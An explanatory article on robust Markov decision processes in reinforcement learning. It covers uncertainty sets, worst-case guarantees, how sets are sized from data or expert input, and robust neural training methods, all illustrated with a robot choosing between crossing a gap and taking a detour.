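# Does planning over an uncertainty set make reinforcement learning agents safe under distribution shift?

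## What is a robust Markov decision process, and which failures is it meant to prevent?

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) is a mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions without knowing exactly how the world will respond to them. It extends the ordinary MDP, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A robust MDP replaces the ordinary MDP's single description of how the world responds with a set of descriptions, and its solution is the behaviour with the best worst-case result across that set.

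The idea matters for safety because agents rarely work in the conditions they were trained in. Engineers train a robot in a simulator and then run it on a factory floor, or fit a model to last year's data and use it this year. Any difference between training and deployment conditions is distribution shift. When a policy performs worse on the real system than in the simulator because of this shift, roboticists call the loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

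### The ordinary model

A state describes the agent's situation at one step, for instance a robot's position and speed. An action is one of the choices available to the agent in that state. The transition kernel $P$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The Markov property means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward $r(s,a,s')$ is a number that scores each step.

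A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent one may use everything that the agent has seen so far, and either kind may choose at random. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the field, scores a policy by its expected discounted return:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

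Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the runs that the policy $\pi$ can produce when transitions follow the kernel $P$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

If the kernel is known, dynamic programming finds the best policy. Write $v(s)$ for the value of a state, the expected return from that state onwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

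$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

Value iteration starts from any guess at $v$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the true values, and the maximizing actions form an optimal policy.

Suppose a robot has to reach the far side of a gap. It can take a short crossing, with a reward of 10 if it gets over and −50 if it falls, or a detour with a certain reward of 5. If the probability of falling is $q$, the crossing has an expected reward of $10(1-q)-50q = 10-60q$. The engineers' best estimate of $q$ is 0.05, which gives the crossing an expected reward of 7, so an ordinary planner sends the robot across.

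Some designers prefer to cap a harm instead of penalizing it in the reward. A constrained MDP adds a second signal, the cost, and a budget $d$. The policy has to maximize expected return while keeping expected cost at or below $d$. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.06, the crossing satisfies the constraint, since its expected cost at the estimated $q$ is 0.05.

### From one model to a set

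All of these calculations take $P$ as given. In practice, $P$ is a nominal model, the single best estimate from a simulator or a fit to data. In the example, the crossing and the detour break even at $q=1/12$, or about 0.083, so an error in $q$ of just over three percentage points can lead to the wrong choice.

This sensitivity prompted the theory. Iyengar (2002), in the report *Robust dynamic programming* (published as a journal article in 2005), complained that practitioners estimated transition probabilities from historical data and then planned as though the estimates were exact, a practice that could seriously degrade performance. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, likewise started from the observation that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of those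 probabilities are often far from accurate.

Satia and Lave had already treated the problem as a game in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). They adapted an existing algorithm to the most pessimistic and most optimistic cases, and also gave a Bayesian alternative that puts a probability distribution on the unknown kernel. Iyengar pointed out that they did not explain how to construct the set of candidate kernels or show that their procedure for evaluating a policy converges. In 1994, *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* described each unknown distribution by a finite list of linear inequalities and gave new algorithms for the pessimistic case. The 2005 papers added sets that come directly from statistical estimation and a fast method for solving problems that use them.

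The robust objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, which some papers call the ambiguity set. The order of the two operations matters. The planner commits to a policy first, and the minimum then picks the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that is worst for that particular policy. The resulting number is the policy's worst-case value. Authors often describe the minimization as the move of an adversary called nature. Nobody has to believe that the world is hostile for this to make sense: the adversary is a device for finding a number below which no kernel in the set can push the expected return. If the kernel met in deployment belongs to the set, a condition known as coverage, the worst-case value is a certificate, a proved lower bound on the policy's performance.

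Suppose the engineers have watched only a few test crossings, so $q$ could lie anywhere in the interval [0.007, 0.093]. The value of the crossing then ranges from about 4.4 to 9.6. The robust planner takes the detour because the crossing's worst-case value, $10-60\times 0.093\approx 4.4$, is less than the detour's 5. If the interval were [0.02, 0.08], the worst case would be 5.2 and the robot would cross. The estimate of $q$ is 0.05 in both cases, so the decision changes only because the interval is narrower.

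A robust cost budget likewise requires the policy to stay within the budget under every kernel in the set. The crossing meets the budget of 0.06 under the nominal model, but its expected cost can reach 0.093 over the wider interval.

### The robust Bellman update

Real problems have many steps, and a planner cannot list every policy and every kernel. The 2005 papers showed that a small change to the Bellman equation is enough:

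$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows for state $s$ and action $a$. Robust value iteration repeats this update, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary value iteration.

The only new computation is the inner minimum. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that needs little more than sorting when each transition probability has its own interval. The procedure first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the next state of lowest value and filling each one to its upper limit before moving to the next. For the crossing, falling starts at 0.007 and getting over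 at 0.907. The remaining 0.086 all goes to falling, which raises its probability to 0.093.

Other sets need a short numerical search. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui build sets from likelihood and entropy measures, and report that using them in an infinite-horizon problem increases computation by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. They also report that, in a path-planning problem, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. A robust strategy should do better in the worst case, because it is designed to, so the more useful finding is that it still did so with a crude guess.

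### Why rectangularity matters

The robust update uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is valid only if the uncertainty set contains every combination of these distributions, an assumption called rectangularity.

An example from Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong otherwise. One unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs two states, A and B, and only the first step counts. In A the best action earns $1-p$ on average. In B a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns $2p-1$. Taken alone, A is at its worst when $p=1$, and the risky action in B is at its worst when $p=0$. A state-by-state calculation therefore values both states at 0 and plays safe in B. But $p$ cannot be 1 and 0 at once. Let the agent start in A or B with equal probability and, in B, toss a coin between the two actions. Its expected return is

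$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac14(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ may be. The state-by-state calculation misses this better policy because it allows the adversary a combination of moves that the set rules out.

Under rectangularity, the mismatch disappears because the adversary chooses state by state, just as a policy does. Finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is then itself an MDP in which the adversary's actions are the allowed distributions, so dynamic programming can solve it for the same reason it solves the ordinary problem. Without rectangularity or a similar structure, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. Grand-Clément shows this by using the uncertainty set to encode a classic hard problem, deciding whether a closed route through a network can visit every node exactly once.

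The assumption has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, each action in each state has its own separate range of probabilities. The set is then $(s,a)$-rectangular, and for the discounted problems considered here a stationary policy that never randomizes is enough. If instead the probability attached to one action must always be twice that attached to another action in the same state, nature has to choose for the whole state at once, though still independently of other states. Such a set is $s$-rectangular, and the best policy may have to randomize, as the coin toss in state B suggests. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), these two structures are essentially the only ones that allow a general dynamic-programming solution without further restrictions on the rewards. Planners accept the assumption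 for this reason, even though it makes their policies more cautious when the real unknowns are linked across states.

Iyengar distinguished a dynamic adversary, which can choose new transition probabilities at every visit to a state, from a static one, which chooses them only once. The static adversary is often more realistic because the true probabilities are usually fixed, though unknown. Iyengar proved that both give the same worst-case value for a stationary policy.

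The difference matters for an agent that can learn while it acts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the set holds just two kernels. Under one, the first of two actions always leads to a rewarding state, and under the other, the second action does. With the best stationary policy, the agent chooses between the actions with equal probability at every step, for a return of about 2.4 at $\gamma=0.9$. With memory, it can choose at random once, infer the kernel from the result and act correctly from then on, for a return of about 4.3. This advantage disappears if the set also contains all mixtures of the two kernels, because under an even mixture both actions are equally likely to lead to the rewarding state. Most sets that make planning tractable include such mixtures, and the resulting policies do not adapt to what the agent observes.

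### Kinds of shift and kinds of failure

Estimation error in the kernel is one way for deployment to differ from training. The crossing robot could meet several others:

- Dynamics: rain makes the surface slippery, and $q$ rises from 0.05 to 0.09.
- Observations: the surface is unchanged, but a fogged camera reports the robot to be half a metre from where it stands.
- Actions: a worn motor delivers four fifths of the force that the policy commands.
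- Timing: commands arrive a fraction of a second late, so each one answers a situation that has already passed.
- Task meaning: during training "the exit" was always the door on the left, and in the new building it is on the right.
- Reward: the designers priced a fall at −50, while the real damage is ten times that.

An uncertainty set over kernels directly covers changes in dynamics. It can also cover some changes in actions, since a weak motor changes the distribution of next states for a given command. It can cover delays if the designers include pending commands in the state. The remaining cases fall outside the basic model, which assumes that the agent sees the true state and that the reward reflects what its designers want. Suilen and colleagues describe extensions to agents that only partly observe the state, and Grand-Clément devotes a chapter to links with other models, including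 those with uncertain rewards. Each extension needs its own uncertainty set over observations or rewards, which a set of kernels does not provide.

These shifts can cause two kinds of failure. An agent may lose its competence, as when the robot slips, stalls or falls because its skills no longer match the surface. Or it may stay competent but do the wrong thing, as when the robot crosses without stumbling and then heads for the wrong door. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization if the training reward was correct. It is harder to notice than a fall, because skilled movement towards the wrong door can look like success for some time. An agent that still works well can also get much further in doing the wrong thing.

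The founding papers on robust MDPs addressed the loss of competence. Iyengar's formulation treats transition probabilities as uncertain but the reward for each transition as known. A robust plan therefore protects the agent's performance on whatever reward the designers specified, whether or not they chose it well.

### Planning and learning

So far, the policy has come from an exact planner, which takes the reward function and the uncertainty set as inputs and computes a value for every state. Most reinforcement learning today works differently. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish model-based methods, which estimate a model from data and then plan on it, from model-free methods, which learn how to act from sampled experience without building a model. Policy gradient methods are model-free, and many developers use them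 to train neural networks. They run the current policy, record the rewards and adjust the network's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

The two approaches differ in what they determine about situations that never came up. Grand-Clément points out that a policy can be optimal from a given starting point and still act badly in states that it never reaches from there. Value iteration avoids this because it returns a policy that is optimal from every state. Robust value iteration does too when the uncertainty set is rectangular and, in the $s$-rectangular case, also convex (containing all mixtures of its members). The planner's policy is thus optimized for the stated reward in every state of the model, because the calculation covered them all.

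A trained network has no such guarantee, because the reward shapes it only through the episodes sampled in training. Two networks can earn identical returns in every training episode and still act differently in a situation that none of those episodes contained. Robust training methods for networks also have to approximate the inner minimum, for instance by training a second network as the adversary, so a theorem about the exact recursion does not automatically hold for the networks they produce. Claims about robust MDPs can therefore be trusted much further when they concern the planner than when they concern a trained network.

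The most common way to prepare a network for varied conditions is not a worst-case method at all. In domain randomization, developers draw training environments at random from a fixed distribution $D$, varying friction, mass or lighting, and maximize the average return:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\big[R(\pi,P)\big]$$

Domain randomization, like robust planning, replaces the single model with many, but it can lead to the opposite action. If $q$ is uniformly distributed over [0.007, 0.093], its average is 0.05 and the crossing is worth 7 on average, so an agent trained well with domain randomization will cross, while the robust planner takes the detour. Widening the interval to [0, 0.1] leaves the crossing's average value at 7 but lowers its worst-case value to 4.

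## What is guaranteed, and when does the set contain the real dynamics?

A robust plan comes with a number, its worst-case value, and the guarantee is a statement about that number. Write $P^{\circ}$ for the kernel that the agent meets in deployment. Then, for any policy $\pi$:

$$\text{if } P^{\circ}\in\mathcal{P},\ \text{ then }\ R(\pi,P^{\circ})\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$$

When $\mathcal{P}$ contains $P^{\circ}$, the inequality holds because the right-hand side is the smallest return that $\pi$ gets under any kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, and $P^{\circ}$ is one of those kernels. This is true of every policy, however it was trained, so in practice the guarantee depends on coverage, meaning whether $\mathcal{P}$ contains $P^{\circ}$. Without coverage, the inequality does not bound how far the return may fall.

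The guarantee applies to expected return, which is an average over many runs. If $q$ lies between 0.02 and 0.08, the crossing has a certificate of 5.2, but as many as eight robots in a hundred may still fall and score −50. In the lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023), Petrik distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as the weather during a season of pest control, while epistemic uncertainty is about the model, such as how the pest responds to a pesticide. The robust objective takes the worst case over the epistemic uncertainty and averages over the aleatory uncertainty.

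Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves the same result for problems with continuous states and shows that the bound holds from every starting state at once. Ramani also shows that ordinary planning on estimated probabilities does not guarantee such a bound. For some problems, at every finite sample size, the value predicted by the estimated model is not a valid bound on real performance at any confidence level above some threshold.

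The reason is a selection effect called the optimizer's curse, which Ou and Bi (2024) discuss in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of robust MDPs. A planner picks the option with the highest estimated return, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose ten crossings all have a true fall probability of 0.05, and engineers test each one 100 times and choose the one with the fewest falls. On average, the chosen crossing will show about two falls, which predicts a return of 8.8, while the real return is 7.

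### An assumption that people can inspect

Every plan relies on assumptions about the world. A robust plan depends on the uncertainty set containing the real dynamics, and the strongest argument for the method is that this assumption is explicit, so people can check it. If the set limits $q$ to between 0.007 and 0.093, a maintenance worker who has seen the floor after polishing can object that 0.15 is possible, and the engineers can widen the interval and plan again. An ordinary plan makes the stronger assumption that $q$ is exactly 0.05, and nothing in its output draws attention to it.

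The method also needs only a set of possible models, not probabilities over them. As Petrik notes, the distribution over possible models is often unknown, and the robust objective uses a minimum over the set in its place. Domain randomization requires a distribution, so two teams that agree $q$ lies between 0 and 0.1 but disagree about how likely the high values are will get different average returns.

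A low certificate is useful too. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, consider settings such as medicine and agriculture, where people have to compute a policy from logged data without trying it out. If the certificate is low, they find out before deployment and can collect more data, keep the existing policy or build a better model.

None of this ensures that the set contains the real dynamics. Engineers could guarantee that by including every conceivable kernel, but the resulting plan can perform so poorly that it is useless, so they need a reason to choose a particular size. Ou and Bi classify uncertainty sets by mathematical form into parametric sets, sets that limit moments such as means and variances, and sets that limit the distance from a nominal model. Whether a set contains the real dynamics depends less on its form than on the evidence used to choose its size.

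### Sets built from observed transitions

The most principled way to choose the size of an uncertainty set is to use statistics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) uses a history of observed transitions to derive a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$, which the user fixes in advance. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. If the region contains the true parameters, the policy achieves at least its worst-case value, so this guarantee holds with confidence of at least $1-\beta$.

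Hoeffding's inequality gives such a region for a single unknown probability. If a fraction $\hat q$ of $N$ independent crossings end in a fall, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true $q$ lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of $\hat q$. With 50 falls in 1,000 simulated crossings and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.043. This gives the interval [0.007, 0.093] used earlier, and the robot takes the detour. With 500 falls in 10,000 crossings the margin shrinks to 0.014, so $q$ is at most about 0.064. The worst-case value of the crossing rises to about 6.2 and the planner returns to the crossing. If the observed rate stays at 0.05, the decision changes at about 1,660 crossings.

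A realistic kernel contains many distributions, and the guarantee needs all of them inside the set at once. Take a problem with 400 state-action pairs and give each pair its own independent 95% region. The chance that all 400 regions contain the truth is about one in a billion. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error $\delta$ among the pairs. Petrik and Russell write out the set that results. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it contains every distribution $p$ with

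$$\lVert p-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\,\ln\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\bar p_{s,a}$ gives the observed frequencies, $n_{s,a}$ is the number of observations of the pair $(s,a)$, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The distance on the left is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions and cannot exceed 2.

These sets are large. In one of Petrik and Russell's examples, ten observed transitions lead from one state to three possible next states. At 90% confidence the formula gives a radius of about 1.05, so a next state that occurred three times in ten could have a probability as high as 0.82. The term $2^S$ also makes the radius grow with the number of states. With 100 states and 4 actions, a radius of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 15,700 observations of each state-action pair, or more than six million in all.

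Petrik and Russell regard such sets as too conservative to be practical, and build smaller ones with Bayesian statistics. They update a prior distribution over kernels with the data and sample many kernels from the posterior. For each state-action pair, they find the smallest radius around the average that leaves out less than a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples, so the justification for the set's size depends on both the prior and the data.

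The change can reverse a decision. If the prior treats every value of $q$ as equally likely, 50 falls in 1,000 crossings give a 95% interval of about 0.038 to 0.065. The worst-case value is then about 6.1, so the robot crosses, whereas under Hoeffding's inequality it went round on the same data. The prior has little effect here, since an exact binomial interval, which needs no prior, is almost identical. Hoeffding's margin is wide because it has to hold even for probabilities near one half, where observed frequencies vary most from sample to sample. When data are scarce, the prior matters more and a mistaken one does more harm.

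The two guarantees also mean different things. A confidence region treats the kernel as fixed and the data as random, so a 95% procedure would miss the true kernel in at most 5% of repeated data sets. A Bayesian set is conditioned on the observed data and treats the kernel as random, so its 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior. Because they need this prior, Bayesian sets lose part of robust planning's advantage of not requiring probabilities over models.

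Full coverage is in fact more than the guarantee requires. Petrik and Russell show that a policy's computed value $\hat v$ is a valid lower bound if, for every state $s$ and the action $a$ that the policy takes there,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}P^{\circ}(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v(s')$$

The worst distribution in the set has to be at least as bad for this policy as the real one. For example, only high values of $q$ hurt the crossing. A one-sided Hoeffding bound on the 1,000 crossings puts $q$ at or below 0.089 with 95% confidence. A set containing only 0.089 gives a worst-case value of 4.7, which is a valid bound for every smaller $q$, even though the set contains none of them.

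Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, uses this slack. It solves the robust MDP, fits the sets to the resulting value function, and repeats until the guarantee holds for the current solution. RSVF can reach the same confidence with smaller sets than an ordinary confidence region, which makes the guarantee hold for all policies and value functions at once.

### More simulator data does not correct the simulator

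All these methods assume that the data come from the kernel that the agent will later face. Petrik and Russell state this as their only assumption about the data set. But the 10,000 crossings took place in a simulator, so the interval [0.036, 0.064] describes the simulator's fall rate.

Suppose the real floor is smoother than the simulated one and the real fall probability is 0.15. The crossing is then worth $10-60\times 0.15=1$, which is less than both its computed worst-case value of 6.2 and the certain 5 from the detour. A million simulated crossings would shrink the margin to 0.0014 and raise the computed worst case to about 6.9, but the real value would still be 1. With 1,000 crossings the robot took the detour and collected 5, so the extra data led to a worse decision. The earlier interval did not contain 0.15 either, but scarce data made it wide, which happened to make the robot choose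 the detour.

The total error has two parts:

$$|q_{\text{real}}-\hat q|\ \le\ |q_{\text{real}}-q_{\text{sim}}|\ +\ |q_{\text{sim}}-\hat q|$$

The last term is sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds. The term before it is the simulator's own error, 0.10 in the example, which no number of simulated crossings can reveal. Ramani proves a general result of the same form for a policy that is deployed under a different distribution of disturbances from the one that produced the samples. The loss splits into a statistical part, which typically shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, and a part that reflects the mismatch between the two distributions.

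With 10,000 crossings, the top of the interval is about 0.02 below the break-even point of 0.083. The choice of route therefore depends on whether the simulator's fall rate could be wrong by more than two percentage points. If the engineers think it could, the planner should take the detour, however many simulated crossings they have run.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, draw the same distinction for sets centred on a nominal model. If the model comes from logged data and deployment matches the conditions of logging, the radius can shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}$, where $N$ is the sample size. But if deployment brings a new season, a supplier's failure or the sim-to-real gap, the radius has to account for errors in the model's structure. $N$ does not determine that radius, so a formula that shrinks it to zero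 as $N$ grows is unsafe after such a shift.

### Choosing a radius by hand

Many papers on robust reinforcement learning leave the question to the user. As Ramani observes, this literature usually takes the radius as fixed and known, and studies how well an agent can learn when the nominal model is unknown. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, follow this pattern. Their set contains every next-state distribution within a divergence $\sigma$ of the nominal one:

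$$\mathcal{P}(s,a)=\{\,p:\ D\big(p,\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\sigma\,\}$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal model. The user supplies $\sigma$, and the theorems give the amount of training experience that suffices to find a nearly optimal robust policy for it. The lower bound on deployment performance still depends on the condition that the true environment lies inside the set.

The choice of $D$ decides which errors a ball of given radius covers. Three measures are common:

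- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A ball around 0.05 needs a radius of 0.10 to reach a fall probability of 0.15.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'} p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{P_0(s'\mid s,a)}$, depends on ratios of probabilities. The same shift, from 0.05 to 0.15, needs a radius of about 0.07.
- Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between states to turn one distribution into the other, so confusing two nearby states counts for less than confusing two distant ones.

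An uncertainty set defined by KL divergence excludes any event that is impossible in the nominal model, even a dangerous one. Suppose the simulator has no slippery patches, so the simulated robot never falls. Any fall probability $q$ above zero is then infinitely far from the nominal model, and no finite radius includes it. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless prefer KL and the related chi-squared divergence for agents that learn by exploring a single training environment. With total variation, worst-case performance can depend on states that the agent hardly ever visits in training and so has little chance to learn about. Excluding rare events from the set makes learning easier, but they remain just as likely in deployment.

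*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) uses optimal transport cost, a family of measures that includes Wasserstein and total variation distance and remains valid when one distribution gives probability to states that the other rules out. It also lets designers choose what counts as a large error. In the paper's experiments, the cost of replacing the nominal next state with another depends on how much each coordinate of the state, such as a position or a speed, changes in that step. Let $\rho_i$ be the change in coordinate $i$ divided by the change that the nominal model predicts. The cost is the average of $(\rho_i-1)^2$ over all coordinates. If every coordinate changes by four fifths of the predicted amount, the cost is $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$. An engineer can read a radius of 0.04 as an allowance for changes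 20 per cent smaller or larger than predicted. This makes the radius easier to debate, though the engineer still needs a reason to choose 20 per cent rather than 40.

Most radii are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe a shop that can bound the error in its forecast of average demand but cannot convert that bound into a KL radius. If orders follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, a rise in the average from 1 to 2 orders a day gives a KL divergence of about 0.39, while a rise from 100 to 101 gives about 0.005. Covering an error of one order therefore requires a radius nearly eighty times as large when the forecast is 1 order a day as when it is 100.

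### Naming what may change

People often know more about what may change than about distances between distributions. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses this knowledge in a method called Robust OPE. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would perform, which matters in fields such as healthcare, where trying out a policy may harm patients. In Robust OPE, an expert specifies which variables may shift in deployment. The method computes the policy's worst-case value over changes in the distribution of those variables, while keeping the conditional distribution of everything else given those variables the same as in training.

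Data on real shifts give one reason to restrict the set. Singh and colleagues compared census records from ten US states, loan records from two periods and medical records from 11 hospitals. Only 4 of 28 features shifted between loans made before and after 2006. Most other comparisons also showed shifts in only some features, although every feature shifted between a few pairs of states. A set that lets every feature shift at once therefore guards against many situations that seldom occur. In experiments with synthetic and healthcare data, Robust OPE gave less pessimistic estimates than methods that allow any feature to shift.

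Experts can usually name the variables that shift, but Singh and colleagues concede that experts may be unable to give the size of the shift. Robust OPE therefore needs another number, $\alpha$, to limit it. The probability of any value of the shifting variables can grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the simulated crossings took place on a wet floor. The robot fell in 32 per cent of those and in 2 per cent of the others, which gives the overall rate of 0.05. If wet floors can become at most twice as common, the worst-case $q$ is $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.32=0.08$ and the crossing is worth 5.2, slightly more than the detour. If they can become three times as common, the worst-case $q$ is 0.11 and the crossing is worth 3.4. The engineers can use weather records to determine how much more common wet floors could become. They should also check the simulator's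 fall rate on wet floors, which the calculation assumes is correct.

One version of Li and colleagues' method uses no radius. The designer lists several plausible kernels, such as one each for low, normal and peak demand, and the uncertainty set contains these kernels and their mixtures, which can differ from state to state. The more the listed kernels differ, the larger the set. For the robot, the list might be a dry floor with $q=0.05$, a damp one with 0.09 and a wet one with 0.15. The worst-case value is 1 and the robot takes the detour. An icy floor with $q=0.3$ is outside the set because no mixture of the listed floors is more slippery than the wet one.

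Queeney and colleagues object to such structured sets because disturbances take many forms that are hard to model in advance, and a method that protects against a few named parameters may fail when something else changes. Singh and colleagues object to general sets because they produce estimates so low that they rule out useful policies. Both objections are right. If an unlisted factor changes, a general ball still covers changes up to its radius, while a structured set gives no protection. A structured set is better when people know the system well enough to name what varies, because each parameter is then included for a reason.

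### What evidence could justify a radius for shift?

Data from the target system are the most direct evidence. Suppose the engineers run 100 crossings on the real floor and see 15 falls. The exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the probability of a fall is about 0.086 to 0.235. Throughout that interval the crossing is worth at most 4.8, so the detour is better, which a million simulated crossings could not show.

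The trials also involved 15 falls. In medicine or driving, a guarantee may be meant to avoid the need for this kind of evidence. The engineers can run fewer trials if they use them only to measure the simulator's error, but they still need trials in the conditions that matter, because a week of tests on a dry floor does not justify a radius for the rainy season.

Physical bounds need fewer trials. Li and colleagues note that many robots follow equations with a handful of unknown parameters, such as joint friction, motor strength and link masses. A manufacturer's tolerances or a building standard may limit each parameter to a range. Engineers can then simulate the crossing across the permitted range of floor friction and find, say, that $q$ runs from 0.03 to 0.12. The worst-case value is 2.8, and the justification for the set now depends on the equations rather than on how many crossings they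 ran at one setting. If dust also makes the robot lose its grip, and the simulator has no dust, the correct range of friction still gives the wrong range of $q$.

When no such equations exist, developers can build a nominal model from one group of sites, measure its error at held-out sites, and set the radius to the largest error they find. Suppose they measure the error at 11 held-out hospitals and then deploy at a twelfth. If nothing distinguishes the twelfth in advance, each of the 12 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the radius has at least an 11 in 12 chance, or about 92 per cent, of being large enough. Raising that to 95 per cent would require measuring the error at 19 hospitals.

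Here the effective sample size is the number of environments. With thousands more patients at each hospital, developers could measure the 11 errors more precisely, but they would still have only 11. The argument also fails if developers tested at well-funded teaching hospitals and deploy at a rural clinic, because the new site can then be told apart from the tested ones.

Some recent methods learn the radius from data. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes an investment method that predicts the radius from the current state of the market, widening it in volatile periods and narrowing it in calm ones. In falling markets, the method earned an annualized return of about 52 per cent with a Sharpe ratio of 2.03 (a measure of return relative to volatility), slightly better than a deep-learning method with a fixed radius.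 Each market regime had only 129 test observations, so this small advantage is weak evidence that the learned radius is better.

The part of the evaluation more relevant to safety compares how large a radius each method needs to achieve a given empirical coverage, the share of actual outcomes for which the set was wide enough. This check works in finance because a market produces a new outcome every period, so an investor soon learns whether the sets have been too small. A robot that moves from a simulator to a new building has no record of earlier deployments to test against, unless its developers have kept the results from other buildings.

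## Do robust agents hold up better in shifted simulators and on real machines?

A walking robot's state consists of ten or more continuous measurements, so a planner cannot list every state in a table. Developers instead train neural networks, which only approximate the worst case and can underestimate how bad it is. Suppose the uncertainty set allows fall probabilities up to 0.093, but training never finds one above 0.07. The worst-case value of the crossing then appears to be 5.8 when it is really 4.4, so the robot crosses instead of taking the detour, which is worth 5. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robust training helps a neural network.

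### How networks approximate the worst case

The most direct approach keeps the robust Bellman update and its uncertainty set, and stores the values in a network. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark with 17 robust algorithms, includes one such method, called RFQI. It learns offline, from a fixed record of past transitions with no further access to the environment. Each update of its value network uses the worst next-state distribution within a chosen total variation distance of the recorded transitions.

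Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, use a KL ball instead. Their algorithm extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains a policy network alongside a second network that estimates values. A KL ball contains infinitely many distributions, so the algorithm cannot try them all. It relies on an identity that replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, $\beta$:

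$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[V(s')\big]\;=\;\max_{\beta\ge 0}\Big\{-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}$$

Here $p_0$ is the nominal next-state distribution, $\delta$ is the radius of the ball and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The right-hand side uses only the nominal distribution. If getting over the crossing is worth 10, falling is worth −50, the nominal fall probability is 0.05 and $\delta=0.07$, then the expression in braces has a maximum of about 1, at a $\beta$ of about 50. That is the value of the crossing when $q=0.15$, the highest fall probability in the ball.

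Finding the best $\beta$ separately for every state and action would be slow, so Cui and colleagues train one function to predict it for all of them. They report that this cuts training time by more than 80 per cent compared with RFQI.

A second difficulty is that, when states are continuous, the data usually contain only one next state for any given state and action. The expression in braces then reduces to $V(s')-\beta\delta$, which is highest at $\beta=0$, so the pessimism disappears. Cui and colleagues therefore train a generative network to produce more next states. This centres the ball on the network's estimate of the dynamics, which may be wrong. They also prove that their procedure converges to the best robust policy, but the proof assumes a finite number of actions, while the algorithm they run has continuous ones.

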